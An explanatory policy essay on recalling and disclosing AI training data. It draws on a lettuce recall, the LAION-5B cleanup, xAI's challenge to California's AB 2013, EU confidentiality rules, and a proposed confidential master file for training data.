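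The next day, the FDA reported finding the parasite in a sample of the company's lettuce. The agency withdrew the result on 19 July as a false positive but didn't change its conclusion, which rested on the interviews and the delivery records. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) adds that parasites from different patients were genetically related, which suggests a common source. Confirmation came in October, when *FDA concludes investigation into Cyclospora outbreak* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported positive samples from a farm and a processing plant tied to the recall.

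The recall was much broader than the suspected source. CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the FDA's evidence pointed to one farm that supplied less than 1 per cent of US iceberg lettuce. The company still withdrew all its iceberg from central Mexico. It may have done so out of caution, or because it couldn't tell where that farm's lettuce had gone. ABC7 Los Angeles' *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reports that the recall involved thousands of packaged salad products that combined iceberg with other vegetables.

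The recall also came too late for most of the patients. Illnesses began on 14 June, but the recall notice from Taylor Fresh Foods (2026) covers shredded lettuce shipped on or after 29 June, presumably because people had already eaten the older lettuce or thrown it away. Infections peaked before the recall at more than 1,000 people in a single day, and averaged fewer than two a day in August.

### Recalling LAION-5B

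Lettuce rots, so exposure to a contaminated batch eventually ends even if the recall is slow. But a dataset, or a model trained on it, lasts as long as someone keeps a copy.

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. It was a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them, and LAION took the dataset down.

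In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. LAION had removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million, that matched lists from child protection organisations and Thiel's report. It could remove only these links because the dataset listed each one separately and the organisations had addresses and image hashes to compare them with. If LAION had kept only a description of the dataset, it would have had to discard everything.

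| What LAION might want to recall | Could it? |
|---|---|
| The official download | Yes |
| Individual links | Yes, by publishing a new version |
| Copies of the list on other people's computers | Only if the owners cooperated |
| Images that developers had already downloaded | Only if the developers deleted them |
| What existing models had learned | No |

LAION also published information that let owners of old copies remove the same links, but it couldn't force them to do so. The models were harder to withdraw. Thiel had recommended withdrawing those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

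Cleaning the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The developer would have to train a new model or try machine unlearning, which further training can often undo. A new model might still be able to produce abusive images, because image generators can combine things they learned from separate, lawful pictures. Removing the links was right whatever the effect on later models, since nobody should distribute a list of links to such material.

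### Choosing the unit of record

Records are useful when they track units that somebody can withdraw. Suppliers withdraw shredded lettuce by the production lot, so a record of each leaf would add nothing. Records for a dataset can track each document, because software can delete one document and leave the rest in place.

After training, the smallest thing a developer can reliably withdraw is usually a version of the model. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before the bad data and repeat the later training without it. The amount of training to repeat depends on where the data appeared. If a bad source appeared only in Olmo 3's mid-training, the team could return to the end of pretraining and repeat 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the total, plus post-training. If 1,000 pages from the source were scattered at random through pretraining, the first would probably appear within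 the first 1 per cent of the run, and the team would have to repeat almost all of it.

A developer could therefore greatly reduce the retraining needed for later recalls by keeping disputed or poorly understood sources out of the early stages of training, and by logging which checkpoint came before each source. Anthropic has also studied storing dual-use knowledge in separate modules, which a developer could switch off without retraining the rest of the model.

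The right unit to withdraw also depends on the fault. A novelist wants to withdraw one book. Removing everything that four particular models had written worked best for OLMo 2's harmful answers. A developer can't predict which kind of request it will get, so each document needs several labels, including its address, its collection date, the dataset it came from and any model that wrote or rewrote it. If Olmo 3's web pages were labelled only "Common Crawl", the team could use that label only to withdraw all of them, which would be most of its pretraining data.

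## Trade secrets and who may see the training data

If a developer published records detailed enough to trace and withdraw individual documents, competitors could learn a great deal about how it builds models. Developers object to publishing such records, and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has asked federal courts to block even California's requirement to publish a high-level summary. But a developer can show its data to an inspector without publishing it, and the inspector can learn much more from the data than a reader could from any summary.

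### What a competitor could learn

xAI makes the developers' case most fully in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In its example, any developer can collect rulings from court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, or assembles its own collection of legal briefs, might build a better legal assistant. Rivals who learned the source could then get the same material.

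How much a rival would gain depends on which detail is disclosed. The total amount of data would help little, since nearly every large developer has ticked the same box for it on the EU form. The name of an unusual archive would help more, unless the developer has an exclusive licence to it. Data proportions and filters would probably help most. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models to find a good mix of data, and a competitor that was told such a mix could skip that search.

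AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish their data proportions or filters. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a developer that has invented a cheaper way of selecting data, and could truthfully report that it filters its data without revealing the method. xAI disagrees that this is enough protection, and told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

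Disclosure also invites copyright suits. Popular AI points out that an illustrator who suspects a developer of using her drawings could get a dataset name and a range of collection dates from a summary, which is enough to start investigating. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over pirated books. Fear of such suits gives developers a strong reason to write vague summaries, but it is a poor argument for secrecy, because copyright holders are among the people the EU summary is meant to help.

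### Publication and inspection

Supporters of disclosure say it has several uses. Hattingh notes that knowing the sources of training data helps researchers judge whether someone could have poisoned it, or whether test questions leaked into it and inflated the model's scores. A published record also lets people check which models were trained on data later found to be dangerous, just as an ingredient list lets them check which products contain an ingredient later found to be toxic.

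*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done so. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments support the first claim. But a summary of the training data can't show whether the developer removed the dangerous material. Somebody has to screen the data itself, and an inspector who had promised to keep it secret could do that as well as anyone.

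Publication has one advantage over inspection, because outside researchers may look for anything, while an inspector mostly looks for problems she already knows about. The Allen Institute published all of Olmo 3's preference data, which allowed researchers to discover that some of it rewarded unsafe answers. A few officials with the same files might never have tried that analysis.

### xAI's property claim

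xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, it said, gave away no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

xAI's first claim relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret can count as property. xAI argued that a secret is worthless once published, so forcing a company to publish it is a per se (outright) taking, like seizing land for a road. Hattingh knew of no earlier case in which anyone had won that argument for a trade secret.

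xAI also made a more conventional argument, that the law is a regulatory taking, a rule that damages property so badly that the state should pay for it. Courts weigh three things in such cases:

1. how much the rule costs the owner
2. what the government is doing and for what public purpose
3. whether the owner had invested with a reasonable expectation that the rule wouldn't exist

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping data. It hadn't alleged that any of its datasets was unique, that its datasets were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual.

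Courts can accept evidence of a trade secret under seal, which makes this requirement less unfair, because a company doesn't have to reveal its secret in public to prove that it has one. xAI could still submit sealed evidence later in the case.

Other developers' disclosures also weaken xAI's claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries. If California accepts these as sufficient, xAI would have to explain why an equally general summary would harm it more than it harmed them. But those summaries are harmless largely because they reveal so little, and xAI would have a better case if California required useful detail.

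### Pesticides and cigarettes

Two earlier cases show what could decide the property claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose health and safety data the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court held that the data could be property, and that Monsanto's claim depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data.

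| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it destroyed the data's value |
| After September 1978 | The agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

Even for the middle period, the Court wouldn't block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

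California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, so its position on any data it chose after the signing resembles Monsanto's after 1978. Its claim is stronger for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023, because the law also covers models released as early as 2022. xAI says it relied on state and federal trade secret laws. Hattingh replies that those laws have always competed with the public's interest in information, and that there was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data. In any case, a competitor in 2026 has much less to gain from the data behind a 2023 model.

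The other case favours xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as a taking. The lead opinion held that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" to justify destroying valuable trade secrets. It distinguished Monsanto's case because Monsanto had received a valuable registration in return for its data, while the tobacco companies would get only permission to keep selling a legal product.

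California could argue, as Hattingh suggests, that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. The Boston court's reasoning is a problem for that argument, although it doesn't bind courts in California. The more important difference is that AB 2013 requires less detail. A list of a cigarette's ingredients in order of quantity reveals most of the recipe. The equivalent for a model would be a list of every data source ranked by its share of training, which AB 2013 doesn't require.

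The pesticide law also suggests a compromise. After 1978 it opened health and safety studies to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. A similar AI law would make developers publish their tests of a model's behaviour and show the training recipe only to a regulator.

### Compelled speech

xAI's second claim was that California was forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The outcome depends heavily on which test a court uses.

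| Test | What California must show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal used it |
| A more lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer* | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is not unjustified or too burdensome | California |

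xAI wanted strict scrutiny because, in its view, the law discriminates between viewpoints. The law exempts models used only for security, aircraft or national defence. Supporters had also promoted it as a way to find biased data, so xAI argued that California was trying to change what Grok says by exposing what Grok learned from.

The judge rejected this, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reproduces much of the ruling. He pointed out that the phrase xAI quoted about data "riddled with" biases came from a labour federation, and he found nothing in the statute suggesting that California wanted to influence outputs. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, information that helps customers choose a product. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer trained its model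 on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

The judge thought the law might pass the lenient test too, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which was not enough for an injunction.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the usefulness of the summaries is a legal question. Judge Bernal wrote that later evidence might show the "limited utility of high-level dataset summaries". Much of the research on training data would support xAI on this point, since datasets with identical summaries can produce models that behave differently. xAI is also right that customers learn more about a finished model's performance from tests than from a list of sources. But the law only has to help customers somewhat. They can use a collection date to judge what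 a model is unlikely to know, and a hospital would have good reason to ask questions about a model trained without medical data.

If the evidence goes against California, the state could require more detail to make the summaries more useful, but that would also strengthen the claim that it is taking trade secrets.

### Vagueness and the appeal

xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague to obey. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI complained that it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. Judge Bernal answered that the law lists the topics to cover, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left some questions open, including whether the law covers only the data used in training or everything a developer used while building the model.

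xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Outside groups filed briefs on California's side in July. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly.

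Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, on its speech claim could threaten other laws, such as those that make developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. A ruling for the company on property or vagueness would probably threaten other laws less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win.

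The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the Ninth Circuit rules, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so a decision for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

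A duty to report privately to a regulator might be easier to defend, because the judge distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government. But laws that require reports to the government can also face strict scrutiny. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied it to another California law, which required social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies to the state. Those reports also touched on contested opinions, such as what counts as hate speech, and a list of data sources mostly does not.

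### Licensed data under EU rules

The EU combines the public summary with a private file for the European Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets in what they receive, including source code. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

Suppose a developer licenses forty years of articles from a medical publisher. The public form would show that it had licensed some text, but not the publisher's name or the subject. The Commission can ask for those details and could probably request the contract too. Article 78 prevents officials from making these details public.

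This protects the developer from a rival that would approach the same publisher. But a hospital comparing two models can't learn which one was trained on medical literature, although Judge Bernal gave medical data as an example of something a customer might reasonably want to know. The EU could fix this with little harm to developers by requiring them to disclose the subject of licensed data without naming the seller. A rival would learn that medical articles are useful, but it could have guessed that already.

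Confidentiality also makes it harder to judge the officials. If the Commission obtains the file and takes no action, outsiders can't tell whether officials found the data acceptable or never read the file.

### The drug master file

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that makes an active ingredient may not want its customers, the drug manufacturers, to learn its process. In the United States, it can send the details to the FDA in a drug master file. The procedure works like this:

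1. The supplier submits a confidential description of its process, facilities and materials.
2. It sends the FDA a letter authorising a particular drug manufacturer to rely on the file, and gives the manufacturer a copy.
3. The manufacturer cites the file in its application to sell the drug.
4. The FDA reads the file as part of its review. If something is missing, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the manufacturer only that there is a problem.
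5. If the supplier later changes its process, it must notify the FDA and every manufacturer that relies on the file.

The FDA reviews a master file only when someone applies to sell a product that depends on it, and it doesn't approve the file separately, so having one is no sign of quality. The manufacturer remains responsible for its drug and must still test the ingredient. European regulators divide their version into an open part, which gives the manufacturer enough information to take responsibility for the medicine, and a restricted part, which only the regulator sees.

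### A master file for training data

Master files would suit AI well, because companies often build products on models they didn't train. A firm that sells CV-sorting software built on another company's model can't describe that model's pretraining data. With a master file, the model's developer could give the details to the regulator, and the CV firm could cite the file without seeing its contents. Data vendors could also file this way, so developers could buy a dataset without learning how the vendor made it.

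| Part | Contents | Who holds or sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Open part | Subjects, languages and dates, known gaps, licence restrictions, and uses for which the data is unsuitable | Companies that build on the model or buy the data |
| Restricted part | Every source with its share of each training stage, filtering code, prompts used to write synthetic data, rewards used in reinforcement learning, random samples from each stage, and a hash of each dataset | The regulator |
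| Retained material | The full data, training logs and checkpoints | The developer, which must produce them on request |

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office is the obvious holder of confidential training data, since Article 78 of the AI Act already binds it to secrecy. In the United States, Congress would have to give an agency that role.

The regulator could store the full data as well. At roughly four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining data would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. But a thief who broke into the regulator's computers would then get every developer's data. Leaving the data with the developer avoids this, and the hashes would show whether the developer had altered it since filing.

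An inspector could check the restricted part against the retained data. She could then re-run stretches of training from the checkpoints to see whether that data produced the model, although she might miss a small undeclared addition. She could also use samples of the data to forecast the model's behaviour and use the weights to test it. The developer would have to trust her and her colleagues with nearly everything. xAI already manages that risk with its own staff by giving them access only to the datasets they need and only for as long as a project requires, and it could do the same for an inspector.

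As with drugs, something would have to prompt the regulator to read the file. A rule barring companies from releasing a high-risk product until the regulator has reviewed the files behind it would do this, but it would also delay releases.

### Other ways to give access

Existing and proposed arrangements differ in which claims an auditor can check. The table compares them with a public summary and a master file.

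| Arrangement | Is the record true? | Did this data produce the model? | What does the data imply about behaviour? | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Can't check | Can't check | A few modest predictions | Low |
| Master file | Can check against the data | Can check the stretches she re-runs | Can forecast and test | Regulator's staff see the recipe |
| Court inspection | Can check the works in dispute | Usually can't check | Usually outside the case | The other side's lawyers and experts see the data |
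| Membership queries | Can check one work at a time | Can't check | Almost nothing | Low, but grows with the number of queries |
| Resident evaluators | Can check | Can watch it happen | Can forecast and test | Officials see nearly everything |
| Published data without weights | Can check the contents, but not whether anything is missing | Can't check | Can experiment on other models | Total for the data |

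Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a model was trained on a particular dataset while revealing almost no confidential information, but nobody has yet produced one for the full training of a language model.

Courts already make developers show their data to opponents. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 on a protective order under which OpenAI would let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect training data on a secured computer without an internet connection. xAI cites that order as evidence that training data is a trade secret, but it is equally good evidence that a developer can show such data to the other side's experts without publishing it.

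In a court inspection, a judge can order a developer to search again or punish it for hiding evidence. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September 2026 hearing about magazines used to train Meta's AI. Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge told its lawyer that so low a number "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge's doubts don't prove that Meta used more. But nobody could have questioned a public summary in this way, because it wouldn't have included a count of magazines. However, plaintiffs look for their own works, and a protective order usually stops them from telling a safety regulator about anything else they find.

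Membership queries would let rights-holders find out whether a work is in the training data without filing a lawsuit. A developer that had filed a hash commitment could prove that a record is in the data by revealing the record and a few other hashes. It could also prove that a record is absent if it had sorted the records by their hashes. Suppose a novel's hash is 41b7, and the developer shows that 3fa9 and 5e16 are next to each other in the sorted list. The novel's hash would have to fall between them, so the novel isn't in the list. Somebody would need to check once that the developer had sorted the whole list correctly.

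This works only for exact copies. Shen and colleagues suggest searching for keywords or approximate matches, which would find more but would require the developer to decide how close a match must be to count. A competitor could also submit millions of web addresses and reconstruct much of the source list. Letting people ask only about their own works would mostly prevent that.

Evaluators stationed inside AI companies would have the best view of training. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there. The United States has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. An evaluator who is present during training could hash the data as the program loads it and see the resulting weights, instead of reconstructing the run from logs a year later.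 She could also test the model before release. But she would learn secrets that a competitor would pay for, so the government would need strict rules about where she could work next. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may also become reluctant to report them.

Publishing all the data without the weights would let anyone search it for poisoned examples, bias or their own writing. Outsiders could also fine-tune an open model on parts of the data and see what changed, though the developer's model might respond differently. Without the weights or the training logs, they couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on the published data. Keeping the weights private would stop people from removing the model's safeguards, but publishing the data could spread personal information and dangerous documents. The Allen Institute could publish Olmo 3's data because it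 had chosen sources with publication in mind. A developer that relies on licensed archives usually has no right to republish them.
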